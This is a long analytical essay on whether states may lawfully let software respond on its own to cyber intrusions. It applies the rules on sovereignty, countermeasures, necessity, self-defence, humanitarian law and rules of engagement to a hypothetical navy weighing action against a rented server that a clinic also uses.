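The UN Charter bans the threat or use of force between states. Many governments judge a cyber operation by its scale and effects, so one that destroys property or injures people is likely to count as force. The usual example is Stuxnet, a worm reportedly built by the United States and Israel, which damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Deleting malware from a rented server is far too minor to count as force, but disabling a computer that controls a dam might count.

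### What autonomy changes

For years, lawyers discussed cyber operations and autonomous weapons separately. Even the Tallinn Manual 2.0 does not examine the legal implications of autonomy, as Liivoja and Väljataga (2021) point out in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*.

Schmitt and Haataja have both since concluded that autonomy does not change the legal test. They treat the software as a tool, hold the state that deploys it responsible, and judge the operation mainly by its effects. If a military unit runs the software, the operation counts as an act of the state, whether or not anybody in the unit foresaw the result. The same applies if a private firm runs it on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control. This presumably covers companies working under the American programme.

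A state breaches the rule against intervention only if it means to coerce another state, but it can violate sovereignty or the prohibition on force without intending to. If an automated defence wrongly identifies a foreign server as the attacker's and shuts it down while it is counting votes, the defending state has not intervened, because it did not mean to coerce anyone. It has still violated the other state's sovereignty by disrupting its election.

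It is less clear whether an honest and reasonable mistake excuses a violation, though it sometimes does in human rights law and humanitarian law. Schmitt imagines a countermeasure by state A against state B that spills over and permanently disables equipment in state C. He would not excuse A, even if it had good reason to expect no spillover, because excusing it would leave C to bear the loss with no claim to reparations. He adds that the less control a state has over an operation, the more sense it makes for that state to bear the risk.

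Some of the Tallinn Manual's experts would excuse a reasonable mistake in a countermeasure, because they feared that states could not otherwise defend themselves. Schmitt's stricter view is more convincing for automated defences, because the state using them decides how much to automate and how thoroughly to test, while the state hit by mistake has no say in either.

### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, that a state takes to make another state stop an unlawful act or make reparation for it. Chatham House (2024) stresses that countermeasures may not be used as punishment, and that the conditions on them are meant to prevent escalation. Most of these conditions come from the articles on state responsibility adopted in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a UN body that codifies international law. GCSP's *Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (2024)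 separates substantive conditions, such as proportionality, from procedural ones, such as notice.

A government can settle some of these conditions before any attack, and software can help with others, but several need a person's judgment.

| Condition | What a government can settle in advance | What software can measure | What people must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state has acted unlawfully | Which kinds of act it regards as unlawful | Damage and lost service | Whether this act crossed the threshold |
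| The act is attributable to that state | Known links between hacking groups and states | Which machines and tools the attackers used | Whether a state was behind them |
| The aim is to end or repair the wrong | Which responses can help to do so | Whether the response is working | Whether the response has become a punishment |
| The injured state has demanded an end and given notice | A demand covering a known campaign, perhaps | Whether the message arrived | Whether the case is too urgent for notice |
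| The response is proportionate | A ceiling on its effects | Some of the effects on both sides | Whether the harm is excessive |
| It is reversible where possible | How to undo each permitted action | Whether undoing it worked | What to do if it did not |
| It ends when the wrong ends | An expiry time | Whether the hostile traffic has stopped | Whether the state has stopped or only paused |
| It involves no force and respects human rights | Which kinds of target to exclude | Some signs of what a system does | What an unfamiliar system is for |

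The need to attribute a cyber operation to a state will probably rule out most automated countermeasures. International law allows countermeasures only against states, so a government can't use them against a criminal gang that no state directs. Schmitt thinks an automated system would need a relatively high degree of certainty about which state was responsible.

In *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*, a paper for NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, Stroppa accepts that software can help to identify the attacking computer. But linking that computer to a government may take evidence from outside any network. A defending government could do part of this work beforehand by attributing a long campaign to a state and setting up its software to recognise the campaign's tools. Recognising the tools would help to identify the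 state responsible only until another group copied them.

Giving notice takes time, which is a problem for automated responses. Under the 2001 articles, the injured state must call on the other state to stop, announce its decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate. In urgent cases it may skip the announcement. France, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States reject a strict duty to give notice, arguing that it could reveal secret capabilities or let the other side prepare. Schmitt therefore thinks an automatic response without notice can be lawful if the state can argue convincingly that it had to act without warning.

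On Stroppa's stricter reading, urgency excuses a state from announcing its response but not from first demanding that the other state stop, and the state must establish the urgency in each case. Software can send a demand in a millisecond, but if it responds immediately afterwards, the other government hardly has a chance to comply. It would make more sense for officials to demand an end to a known campaign and let the software respond only if the attacks continue, though whether one demand can cover attacks that haven't yet happened is untested.

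Proportionality means that the response must be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the wrong and the rights at stake, but the two sides' losses don't have to match. A government can set a limit, for example by allowing software to slow one server for at most an hour. Slowing a server for an hour may be trivial or dangerous depending on what the server does, so the limit works only if somebody knows its function.

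Reversibility is easier to build in. The injured state should, as far as possible, choose a measure that lets it resume respecting the other state's rights afterwards. Engineers can use a test network to check whether a command that suspends a process also restarts it. They can also set the measure to expire, which matters because the measure is justified only while the other state continues its wrongful act, as a Hoover Institution paper explains.

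### Necessity

Necessity can excuse an operation on the territory of a state that has done nothing wrong. The operation must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. It must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states whose rights it infringes, or of the international community as a whole. A state can't rely on necessity if it contributed to the peril.

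A state can invoke necessity without proving that an attack was unlawful or that another state was behind it, and the attacker can remain unknown. In that respect, necessity suits software better than countermeasures do. But it is meant for exceptional cases, and France holds that a government decides case by case, at its political discretion, whether to invoke it. A standing rule that lets software act on grounds of necessity would be hard to reconcile with that.

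A government could list essential interests in advance, such as the electricity supply or public health. It should not simply list critical infrastructure, because the interest itself has to be in danger, and an attack on infrastructure does not always endanger it. For example, malware on a power company's billing system affects critical infrastructure without threatening the electricity supply.

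The peril must be objectively established and not merely possible, so a high anomaly score would not be enough. Software can measure part of the peril, such as how many substations have failed and how fast the failures are spreading. It can also check whether its own blocking has worked, but it can't determine whether the hosting company would switch the server off if someone phoned.

An operation's effect on the other state is probably the hardest condition to check automatically. The software would have to determine what else an unfamiliar machine does and how much people in that state depend on it. If its assessment is wrong and the operation seriously impairs an essential interest of that state, Schmitt holds the responding state responsible even if nobody anticipated the harm. He accepts that an automated act of necessity could be lawful, but only with very careful programming.

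Lawyers have not settled whether necessity can ever justify force. The International Law Commission left the question open and the Tallinn Manual's experts were divided, while France says measures taken out of necessity must be peaceful.

### Self-defence

A state that has suffered an armed attack may use force to stop it. According to the International Court of Justice, only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, though the United States claims a right of self-defence against any unlawful use of force. A cyber operation that kills many people would surely qualify. France would also count one that causes considerable economic damage, but other states count only operations that cause death, injury or physical destruction. When Stroppa wrote, no state or international organisation had classified a cyber operation as an armed attack.

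A government can write its chosen threshold into software. But Schmitt warns that a mistake about the law is no excuse, so a state that sets the threshold too low will break international law whenever the software acts on it. Setting it at deaths and destruction is safer, but these are harder to measure. A program monitoring a hospital's network can detect that the ventilators have gone offline, but not whether nurses are keeping the patients alive by hand.

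Even after an armed attack, a state may use force only as a last resort. O'Meara (2025) concludes in *Exploring the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defense in the Cyber Context* that a forcible response is unlawful if firewalls, patches or other passive defences can reliably stop the attack. An automated system can nearly always try a passive defence first. It can measure whether that defence worked, but not whether diplomacy, the police or a milder operation would stop whatever remains of the attack.

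The response must also be proportionate, meaning the state uses no more force than it needs to stop the attack. That can be more or less force than the attacker used. O'Meara would also count the harm that the whole defensive operation does to civilians and other states. If malware might spread so far that nobody can estimate this harm, the state may not be able to use it lawfully. O'Meara therefore advises states to limit their first responses until they know how large the attack is.

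A state must act in self-defence during the attack or soon afterwards, but it has a reasonable period to respond. In many cases this leaves time for a person to decide whether to respond, although the attack may do its damage before they decide.

The case for automation is stronger before an attack. Many lawyers accept that a state may use force against an imminent attack, at least if it would otherwise lose its last chance to defend itself effectively. George Brandis, a former Australian attorney general, gave the example of a cyber operation that could be launched in a split second and kill large numbers of people, and only a machine could react to such an operation in time.

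But a machine would first have to recognise the threat. Haataja imagines a defensive program that finds another state's malware in a power grid at a time of tension. The malware could shut the grid down, but hackers often plant such tools long before they intend to use them, and may never use them. The program would have to judge the other government's intentions, which requires understanding the politics as much as the code. Force would also be unnecessary if the program could delete the malware from the grid.

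Self-defence also depends on attribution, since the state must direct its force at whoever is responsible for the attack. O'Meara notes that this creates difficulties for any automated defence that goes beyond passive measures.

### Targets that nobody has studied

Haataja contrasts automated defences with offensive tools, whose makers usually know the target in advance. The makers of Stuxnet knew which computers the Natanz plant used and tested the worm against that configuration. The worm accidentally spread to other countries but did not deliver its payload there. Lawyers can review such a tool before launch because they know where it will act and roughly what it will do.

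Haataja describes a hypothetical program, "Chaos", that defends a state's government systems and critical infrastructure. If blocking doesn't stop an attack, Chaos traces the source and disrupts the computer there. Lawyers can't review that target in advance because nobody knows which computer it will be. Chaos therefore has to determine during the attack who is responsible, which justification applies and how much harm is acceptable. Haataja thinks some thresholds can be programmed, but that others are political decisions engineers can't encode. If two states run such programs, a conflict could escalate before anyone intervenes.

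The contrast is useful, but it depends more on how much is known about the target than on whether the operation is offensive or defensive. Haataja recognises that a version of Stuxnet that learned its own methods would be harder to predict. The Coreflood takedown was defensive, but investigators had studied the malware and knew how it would respond to a stop command, even though they did not know who owned each computer.

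A countermeasure can also target a system other than the attacking machine. A government could choose a system in the responsible state months ahead, study what depends on it and prepare a reversible way to disrupt it. This would avoid disrupting an unknown server, though Schmitt would class the operation as offensive despite its defensive motive. Someone would still have to establish that the state was responsible.

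Schmitt is less worried than Haataja about automated responses. He thinks the existing rules work and autonomy mostly makes the results harder to predict, which he calls a problem of fact, not law. He can imagine a lawful automatic hack-back, for example when attackers threaten critical infrastructure and the only way to stop them is to exploit a previously unknown flaw in the responsible state's systems.

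Stroppa doubts that software can meet the conditions for any of the three justifications without human involvement, and would let it carry out only retorsion. Retorsion covers unfriendly but lawful acts, such as refusing connections from another state, slowing its operations on one's own network or watching them through a honeypot. It has no proportionality test, and the victim doesn't have to show that a state was behind the attack.

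Stroppa suggests that software could gain access to the adversary's network and leave that access unused until officials decide what to do. States cannot safely treat this as retorsion, because France and Iran hold that the entry itself may violate sovereignty.

Stroppa's doubts rest partly on the claim that programmers can't encode qualitative judgments. That argument is weaker now that language models can write a reasoned assessment of whether a response is proportionate. But the software may never have access to the relevant evidence, which may be in an intelligence report or a conversation between ambassadors. A well-written assessment also doesn't give the software authority to make a political decision.

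Schmitt and Stroppa also address somewhat different questions. Schmitt asks whether an automated response could be lawful, which it could be if the conditions happened to hold, while Stroppa asks whether a government can trust software to determine that they hold. Stroppa's question should matter more to a government that has to answer for every wrong guess.

### Applying the justifications to the clinic's server

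The navy is considering whether to enter the rented server and delete the malware (response 4) or disable the server (response 5). The host state is uninvolved and may not know that the intruder is there.

France would regard deleting the malware as a violation of the host state's sovereignty, because the navy has to break into a system there, but Britain would not. New Zealand's position leaves the question open, because the effects may be too small to count as a violation. The operation would be harder to defend if police carried it out, because they would be exercising the host state's powers without its consent.

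Disabling the server is more likely to be a violation. Whether a short shutdown qualifies is still disputed, but wiping the disks comes closer to a permanent loss of function. If the clinic belongs to a public health service, the host state might also complain that the navy interfered with a governmental function. Neither response is intervention, because the navy isn't trying to coerce the host state, and neither is a use of force unless the outage causes serious injury.

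The navy's state cannot justify either response as a countermeasure against this host state, which has committed no wrong. If the intruder works for another government, the navy's state could take countermeasures against that government, but these would not excuse a violation of the host state's rights.

Even against the intruder's government, the navy may have no unlawful act to respond to, because the intruder has been copying files and most lawyers consider spying by itself lawful under international law. The French view would help, since it treats the intrusion into the navy's network as a violation. But a state that relies on that view would find it hard to deny that its own entry into the server is also a violation.

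The host state has had no chance to act so far, but its legal position could change if somebody told it about the server. A state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate other states' rights. If the host state learned of an unlawful operation and took no reasonable steps to stop it, the host state might be breaking international law itself, and a countermeasure against it might become possible.

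Necessity can justify a response that affects an innocent host state, but the navy's case for it is weak. The theft of files about fuel and spare parts probably doesn't put an essential interest in grave and imminent peril, and blocking the traffic or isolating the infected machine may end it. Necessity might justify deleting the malware if the server were about to trigger it throughout the supply network just as the fleet had to sail to defend the country, and nothing the navy could do on its own systems would stop it.

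Disabling the server would still be doubtful, because deletion would be enough and would spare the clinic. Losing one clinic's bookings may not seriously impair an essential interest of the host state, but losing a national hospital system very likely would.

The navy's state cannot claim self-defence, because copying files is not an armed attack. If the intruder had caused an explosion that killed sailors, the state could use force against whoever was responsible, but the explosion would not make the host state a party to the attack. Some governments and scholars would allow force against attackers on a host state's territory if that state is unwilling or unable to stop them. France rejects this doctrine, and O'Meara considers it legally risky because so few states have clearly supported it. Under it, the navy's state would normally first have to find out whether the host state would act.

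Consent avoids most of these problems. The host state can permit the operation, or have its own police and the hosting company remove the malware. This might take hours or days, but the navy can keep the traffic blocked in the meantime. Unlike the navy, the hosting company also knows that one of its other customers on that server is a clinic.

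## Protecting civilians from defensive cyber operations

How well the law protects the clinic's patients depends partly on whether there is a war. International humanitarian law, which limits what forces may attack and how much harm to civilians they may accept, applies only during armed conflict, and most active cyber defence happens outside it. The wartime rules are still the best place to start, because they cover a commander's duties to bystanders in more detail than any others, and much of the debate over letting machines act alone is about them.

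### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The main rules come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. They also count as customary law, so they bind states that never joined the treaty. *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026) groups the rules under three principles.

Distinction means forces may attack only military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. Proportionality forbids an attack on such a target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

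The principle of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and keep civilian harm low, and to give a warning if circumstances allow. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least.

Suppose that the intruder works for a state at war with the navy's state, and that the rented server is in the enemy's country, so the law of neutrality does not apply. The server began as a civilian object, but the intruder uses it to learn when warships will run short of fuel, which probably makes it a military objective. *International Humanitarian Law and the Conduct of Cyber Hostilities* (Schmitt, 2022) reports that most states and many experts think any military use, however slight, turns a shared object into a lawful target, except for parts that are easy to separate. Such sharing is normal,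 as an article on Ukraine from the Lieber Institute (2026) at the US Military Academy notes, since militaries now fight on land, at sea, in the air and in cyberspace at once, often through the same civilian-owned networks.

The navy may therefore target the server, and the clinic's losses matter mainly for proportionality and precautions. They may count for very little, because the proportionality rule covers death, injury and damage to civilian objects, and a clinic that can't take bookings for a day may have suffered none of these. Schmitt finds the same gap with undersea cables, since cutting one could disrupt life across a whole country without causing the kind of damage that the rule covers. He suggests that states could refrain, as a matter of policy, from attacks on shared systems that would significantly affect "essential civilian functions or services", or could require more than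 slight military use before treating a shared object as a target.

### Which operations count as an attack

Most of these rules protect civilians only against an "attack". The treaty defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary and expressly includes defensive acts, so calling an operation defensive does not exempt it from these rules. States disagree about what counts as violence when an operation harms only computers.

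States broadly agree that a cyber operation counts as an attack under international humanitarian law if it is likely to kill, injure or cause physical damage, even indirectly. CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, a collection of national positions from NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, gives the example of intensive-care patients who die because an operation against the power grid cuts off their hospital's electricity.

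In Israel's view, a cyber operation counts as an attack only if those carrying it out expect it to kill or injure people or to do "physical damage to objects". A "mere loss or impairment of functionality" is not enough. Denmark similarly looks for "effects akin to those of a kinetic attack", meaning one with physical weapons.

France says an operation is an attack if "the targeted equipment or systems no longer provide the service" they were installed for. The loss can be temporary, as long as the adversary has to do something to restore the service. Costa Rica does not require this and counts any disabling, "temporary or permanent, reversible or not", including by ransomware. Germany requires only "harmful effects on communication, information or other electronic systems". Neither Germany nor Costa Rica counts merely breaking in and copying data as an attack.

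Of the 24 states that mention attacks in their published positions, Biggio and Kastelic class six as restrictive and twelve as expansive. The other six leave the matter open. This classification is rough, as New Zealand's position shows. It refers to "physical damage, including loss of functionality, equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack". Biggio and Kastelic take this to mean permanent loss of functionality and class New Zealand as restrictive, but CCDCOE lists it among the states that hold that disabling a system can be an attack.

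Fewer states, eleven in all, have addressed whether data is an "object" that an attack can damage. Seven say it is, Israel and Denmark say it isn't, and two want to study the question further.

In the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2026 Series* (2026), the law professor Rain Liivoja arranges the positions on a scale from physical damage, through damage that forces the owner to replace parts, to loss of function and finally loss of data alone. Four things the navy might do to the server show how the positions differ.

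| What the navy does | If only physical damage counts | If loss of function also counts | If loss of data also counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuts the server down for an hour, after which it restarts by itself | Not an attack | An attack for Costa Rica but not for France | No difference, since the data survive |
| Wipes the operating system, so the hosting company must reinstall it | Not an attack | An attack | An attack |
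| Deletes the clinic's old patient records but leaves the booking system running | Not an attack | Probably not an attack | An attack |
| Ruins a circuit board, so the company must replace it | An attack, at least for those who treat replacing parts as damage | An attack | An attack |

The table applies only if no one would foreseeably be hurt. If the navy could expect a patient to die, all four operations would count as attacks under every view.

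On the restrictive view, the navy could wipe the operating system, and the clinic's bookings with it, without weighing proportionality. It would still have to take "constant care" to spare civilians. This duty covers all military operations, but the commander decides how much care is enough.

If data counts as an object, the server's disk holds both a military objective, the intruder's malware, and civilian objects, the clinic's records. Biggio and Kastelic conclude that an attacker may then have to choose an operation that affects only data, if it would bring a similar advantage with less danger to civilians. For the navy, that would mean deleting the malware (response 4) instead of disabling the server (response 5).

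Schmitt expects states to abandon the restrictive view as their societies come to depend more on networks, but Ukraine gives some reason for doubt. According to Liivoja, despite years of Russian cyber operations, it recently endorsed a position that counts only physical damage and loss of function that requires new parts. Liivoja also considers treaty reform unrealistic for now. Anyone writing rules for an automated defence will therefore have to choose a definition. The broad one is safer, because an operation that follows the rules on attacks will comply under either view.

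### Whether a machine may attack on its own

The main argument against delegation is that machines must not act alone because these rules call for judgment in context and machines can't exercise it.

Applying the rules that protect civilians requires judgement. "Excessive" civilian harm has no unit of measurement, so somebody has to weigh a patient's missed scan against the secrecy of a fleet's fuel orders. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, forces must presume that they are, so somebody has to notice the doubt. The usual test is what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available. Speed and technical difficulty don't lower the standard. Britain says in its statement on the Cyber Policy Portal, a UN research institute's collection of national positions, that the complexity of cyber operations is "no excuse for a lower standard of protection".

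The limits of machines are less certain. Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, calls machine reasoning brittle because a small change in the input can produce an arbitrary result. He cites a medical model that ranked pneumonia patients by urgency and wrongly rated those who also had asthma as low risk. The error arose because doctors had been sending such patients straight to intensive care, where prompt treatment led to good outcomes.

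A current language model would probably not make that mistake about asthma, but it could make a similar one about a network. It may classify a clinic's server as unimportant because the server goes quiet every evening, when the clinic has only closed for the night. Adversaries can also plant misleading signals. Margulies imagines a state that alters unused stretches of its code so that another state's software can't tell a government network from a civilian one.

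Machines might still be allowed to act alone even if they judge badly, because the treaty places its duties on the people who plan or decide on an attack, and people usually decide some time before the weapon takes effect. A commander could choose a target, weigh the expected harm, and then program software to attack only that target. Stuxnet worked roughly like this. It stayed inactive unless it found a particular Siemens control program, and it had an expiry date of 24 June 2012. Some lawyers think it would have complied with distinction and proportionality if a state had used it in a war.

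This reply is convincing for a target like the Natanz plant, where the machinery stayed the same from week to week, but much less so for a rented server.

### When the commander's assessment goes stale

Suppose that at two in the morning the navy's staff examine the server and find only the intruder's files and two abandoned websites. The commander reasonably authorises software to disable the server if the theft resumes. At six, the hosting company moves the clinic's booking system onto the machine, and ten minutes later the theft resumes. The software disables the server as authorised, but the commander's approval was based on a check made before the clinic's system was there.

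The military advantage can change too. If the fleet sailed at five, protecting its fuel orders matters less, and harm that was acceptable at two may be excessive by six. The software may also behave differently after an update or after learning from experience. If the intruder moves to another server, the existing assessment does not cover that machine at all.

An authorisation should therefore last only as long as the facts behind it are likely to hold. Facts about an isolated military radar may hold for weeks, while a hosting company can move its customers between machines in minutes. Software can recheck some facts just before it acts, such as which websites a target server hosts, and stop if they have changed. It will still miss customers who aren't visible from outside.

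The treaty also requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. Some lawyers conclude that software may attack without live supervision only if a person has validated the military target beforehand. In their view, the target must also be easy to identify from technical data and have no connection to civilian systems, and its surroundings must stay the same. The software must be predictable and must stop in cases of doubt.

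These lawyers want a person to control software throughout its response to an attack that nobody planned for. Haataja points out that nobody can study such a program's targets in advance, which supports their view.

Schmitt doubts that armed forces will keep people in control in this way. The law requires only feasible precautions, and he expects militaries to regard human involvement as infeasible once attacks move faster than people can react. But a commander who can't judge a counter-attack in time can usually still block the traffic. So a lack of time is at least as good a reason to limit the software to milder responses as to remove the person from the decision.

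Conventionally, a state that is attacked first assesses whether milder measures would stop the attack, and then responds. An immediate automated response leaves no time for that assessment, so Margulies looks for time before and after the response. He would let a state test its passive defences and milder options in advance, so that its software can respond to an all-out attack at once.

In return, he would require four kinds of precaution where feasible. A state would map its adversaries' networks before any attack, by espionage if necessary. Its software would combine several methods, so that each could catch the others' errors. After responding, the state would help repair collateral damage, for instance by supplying a patch. It would also have independent reviewers examine how the software performed. A state that did all this would get some leeway if the effects of its response went too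 far.

Margulies acknowledges that much of this is a proposal for what the law should become, and he considers repairs the least feasible part. Espionage seems at least as problematic. His example is malware that a state plants in another state's government networks to watch for signs of an attack, and that can strike back by itself. A government that finds this malware cannot know that it is meant for defence. Mapping known adversaries also won't reveal much about a server that the intruder rented yesterday, and several methods can miss the same things if they all rely on the same scan. The leeway is hard to reconcile with Schmitt's view, in his earlier work on sovereignty, that an uninvolved state should not bear the loss from someone else's mistake.

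An assessment can also become outdated even if the facts stay the same, because the person who made it would now decide differently. The philosopher David Danks and the psycholinguist Joseph Danks treat this as one of three obstacles to a morally permissible automated response. People are bad at predicting what they will want. Shoppers who buy a winter jacket on a cold day are more likely to return it. When researchers asked elderly people each year whether they would want various life-sustaining treatments, only about 70% of the answers matched those of the year before.

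A commander who writes a rule in calm conditions may misjudge what a crisis will require. In a Carnegie Mellon University article, David Danks says that people have to "know what they will want to do in a crisis" because they won't have time to deliberate. Realistic exercises that simulate an attack would probably help, by giving commanders some idea of what they would need to do in a real one.

The other two obstacles are attribution, since a response may hit the wrong party, and chain reactions, in which one response sets off others. Danks and Danks assume that only people can be morally responsible, but they argue that an automated response can still be justified, because a delay between a person's decision and its effect doesn't by itself remove the justification. In their view, defensive responses will almost always overcome all three obstacles, while offensive ones usually face a substantial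 burden. Automated spying falls in between, and much depends on the details. A response that overcomes the obstacles may still be wrong for some other reason.

Their verdict on defensive responses is less permissive than it sounds. Blocking traffic surely counts as defensive, but a program that breaks into a server and disables it looks much more like what they class as offensive, whatever the navy's motive.

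### What states can do to prevent harm

Due diligence is a way to demand more care without a new treaty. It requires a state to make every reasonable effort towards a result, but not to guarantee it. Lawyers who apply it to autonomous cyber operations find it in several existing obligations, including the review of new weapons and the precautions required in attack. A state could breach such a duty by never testing its software, but might not if it tested thoroughly and still missed a flaw.

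The word "feasible" is again the weak point. States have published little about how they use such software, so it is hard to say what a careful state normally does. But the measures lawyers propose are fairly concrete, and each prevents a different kind of failure.

Legal review is the first safeguard. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. A review can keep forces from fielding something they could never use lawfully, such as malware that spreads uncontrollably through military and civilian systems. Reviewers must understand the software well enough to predict what it will do in normal use. A modification that alters its function requires a new review, a rule that is difficult to apply to software that keeps learning.

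States disagree about whether every cyber tool needs a review. Australia's statement on the Cyber Policy Portal says only that a cyber capability could require one "in certain circumstances". Schmitt and a colleague argue that cyber capabilities are communications with a computer rather than weapons, but that using them is a method of warfare. If so, parties to the protocol would still have to review them, but other states, such as the United States, would not.

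Schmitt also expects legal reviews to become more hurried. Forces may write code within hours to exploit a flaw they have just found, and the only lawyer on hand may not specialise in cyber operations. A standing defensive system is easier to review, because lawyers can examine how it selects targets long before an attack.

Testing on a copy of a network can reveal commands that don't do what their designers expected, but it can't show what else is running on an unfamiliar server. Someone must therefore also validate the target by confirming that the machine is a military objective and finding out who else depends on it. Validation prevents an attack on the wrong machine if it is recent enough.

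Limits on how far a program can spread keep it from copying itself into systems that nobody chose as targets. Self-termination stops it from acting once the reason for acting has passed. Designers can set an end date, as Stuxnet's did, or have the program switch itself off when a safety feature fails. A minimum confidence level prevents it from acting on a weak guess.

States must also protect civilians under their own control from the effects of enemy attacks. Separating military and civilian networks keeps an attack on a military network from reaching civilian ones, and backups make it easier to recover if an attack does get through. The intruder's state has arguably neglected this duty by working from a server that it shares with a clinic, but the navy still has its own duties towards the clinic's patients.

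A digital emblem might help protect such servers. The International Committee of the Red Cross is developing a machine-readable equivalent of the red cross on a hospital roof, which defensive software could check for before it acts. Liivoja reports that the chosen design was tested in a NATO centre exercise in 2025 and that a phase aimed at real-world testing and adoption began in July 2026. Software must be able to look for the emblem without revealing that it did so, and medical units must be able to switch the emblem off if it puts them at risk.

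The emblem would prevent a machine from mistaking a marked medical system for an anonymous one. But only medical units that humanitarian law recognises may display it. Not every medical facility qualifies, and a small clinic with a rented booking system could easily be left out.

### Outside armed conflict

In peacetime, the navy has less freedom to act against the server, but fewer rules are designed specifically to protect the clinic. The navy's state may not treat the server as a military objective and weigh harm to the clinic against the military advantage of attacking it. If the state needs a legal justification for violating the host state's rights, the conditions on that justification, such as proportionality, also limit harm to civilians.

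However, the rights at stake mostly belong to states. If the navy takes the clinic offline, the host state can complain or decide that the clinic isn't worth a dispute. Under Britain's view of sovereignty, an hour's shutdown may not violate the host state's rights at all.

Human rights law protects people directly, and Australia's statement confirms that it applies to what states do in cyberspace. But Australia says states owe these obligations to "individuals under their jurisdiction". Patients in another country probably do not come under the jurisdiction of the navy's state just because the navy disabled a server they use. Domestic law, such as the German limits on which data police may touch, may help more.

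Victims may not know which body of law applies. CCDCOE's *Scenario 20* describes a hypothetical case in which a state's cyber operation makes a hospital's patient data unavailable, and some patients have to go elsewhere. Investigators can't tell whether the culprit is a political rival or a state already at war with the victim. The legal analysis therefore starts with peacetime rules, then turns to the wartime duty to respect and protect medical units.

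Margulies wants to extend the wartime duty of precautions to peacetime. He argues that any requirement of proportionality implies this duty. If a state could achieve the same benefit with half the inconvenience to civilians, and with little extra effort or expense, the avoidable half is excessive.

The US Defense Department's law of war manual says that even operations below the threshold of force should not be carried out in a way that "unnecessarily causes inconvenience to civilians or neutral persons", but at least one commentator considers this American policy rather than law. The Tallinn Manual calls for "considerable care" with countermeasures and a full assessment beforehand, including mapping the targeted system, but this is only guidance.

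Much of the recent diplomacy on protecting civilians from cyber operations is about war. In 2024 the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent adopted a resolution on the human cost of digital operations to civilians, but its title limits it to armed conflict. The Geneva Academy (2025) expected separate talks on some of the same issues to continue into 2026, as part of an initiative to strengthen political commitment to humanitarian law.

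A state is free to apply the stricter wartime standards to its peacetime operations as a matter of policy. It could treat any loss of function as seriously as physical damage, and require a person to check for other users before software acts on a machine outside the state's own network. The navy would then have to ask the hosting company who else uses the server, unless it had good reason to think the company would warn the intruder.

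## Rules of engagement and commander's intent

A state that wants its forces to check for other users before they touch a foreign server can require this in its rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when, where and how they may use force or take other specified actions. The US military's *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020) centres its definition on "combat engagement with other forces encountered", which hardly fits a supply office with an infected computer. *Control Through ROE in Military Operations* (2021), by Boddens Hosang, a lawyer at the Dutch defence ministry, quotes NATO's definition, which fits better because it also covers "actions which might be construed as provocative". Breaking into a rented server abroad is provocative even if it involves no force.

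The law sets the outer limit of rules of engagement, and governments and commanders then narrow them for their own reasons. In Boddens Hosang's example, the law may allow an artillery battery to fire at a target that nobody on its side can see, but a directive can still require an observer to watch the target, because the government wants fewer civilian casualties than the law would allow.

The navy might require approval from fleet headquarters before anyone acts on a system outside its own network. The lawyers may want this rule because the state hosting that system is uninvolved. The foreign ministry may want it because it is negotiating with that state, and intelligence officers may want it because they are watching the intruder and don't want him to move. None of these reasons appears in the rule, but a duty officer who wonders about it can at least ask.

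### How the rules reach a unit

National authorities approve the rules, or the governing body of an international organisation does so with its members' agreement. Drafters usually start from sample rules, which contain blanks that the staff fill in to suit the operation. NATO has a compendium of these samples, and the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo published a handbook of them in 2009.

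The rules then pass from the strategic level, where politicians and the most senior officers set the operation's purpose, to the headquarters that runs the operation, and then to the units that carry it out. Commanders below the strategic level can usually tighten a rule but not loosen it. Individual soldiers mostly get a card with a simplified version.

A commander can delegate only the authority they hold, and anyone who needs more must request it. The US standing rules of engagement, which are secret, contain a procedure for such requests, and the Army War College's *Strategic Cyberspace Operations Primer* (2023) includes the Army's standard format for requesting cyber effects. Routine protection doesn't require this process. Boddens Hosang doesn't treat the use of antivirus software against randomly spreading malware as a matter for rules of engagement, because civilians defend themselves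 in the same way.

### What the rules leave out

Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state. Rules of engagement set out what subordinates may do, while the intent helps them choose what to do when something unforeseen makes the plan unsuitable. The navy's commander might write that the fleet must be able to sail when ordered, even if that means losing some files to the intruder. A duty officer couldn't work out that priority from the rules.

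Security engineers also use the word "intent", but in a much narrower sense. *Toward an Intent-Based and Ontology-Driven Autonomic Security Response* (2025) defines a security intent as a formal expression with four elements, tied to one alert or a chain of related alerts. The goal is the least intrusive response that still works, which should reduce needless disruption. However, an alert doesn't include operational plans, such as when the fleet sails.

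Agents that learn by trial and error are given their purpose as a score. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) uses a simulated network in which the defending agent loses points when the attacker compromises machines or disrupts services. It also loses points when it restores a machine, because that interrupts service for one time step. Such an agent weighs protection against disruption, but it gives more weight to an interruption an hour before sailing only if somebody has changed the scoring.

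Language models have somewhat weakened the usual objection to delegation, which is that a machine applies only what somebody encoded, while a person reads a rule together with its purpose. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) gave a defending agent in a hacking contest its orders in plain English, including "Patch vulnerabilities but maintain service availability". A commander could explain the intent to such an agent in the same words used for an officer. But someone would still have to tell the agent which computer releases the fuel orders, or that the sailing time changed at the morning briefing.

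### When war pushes authority down

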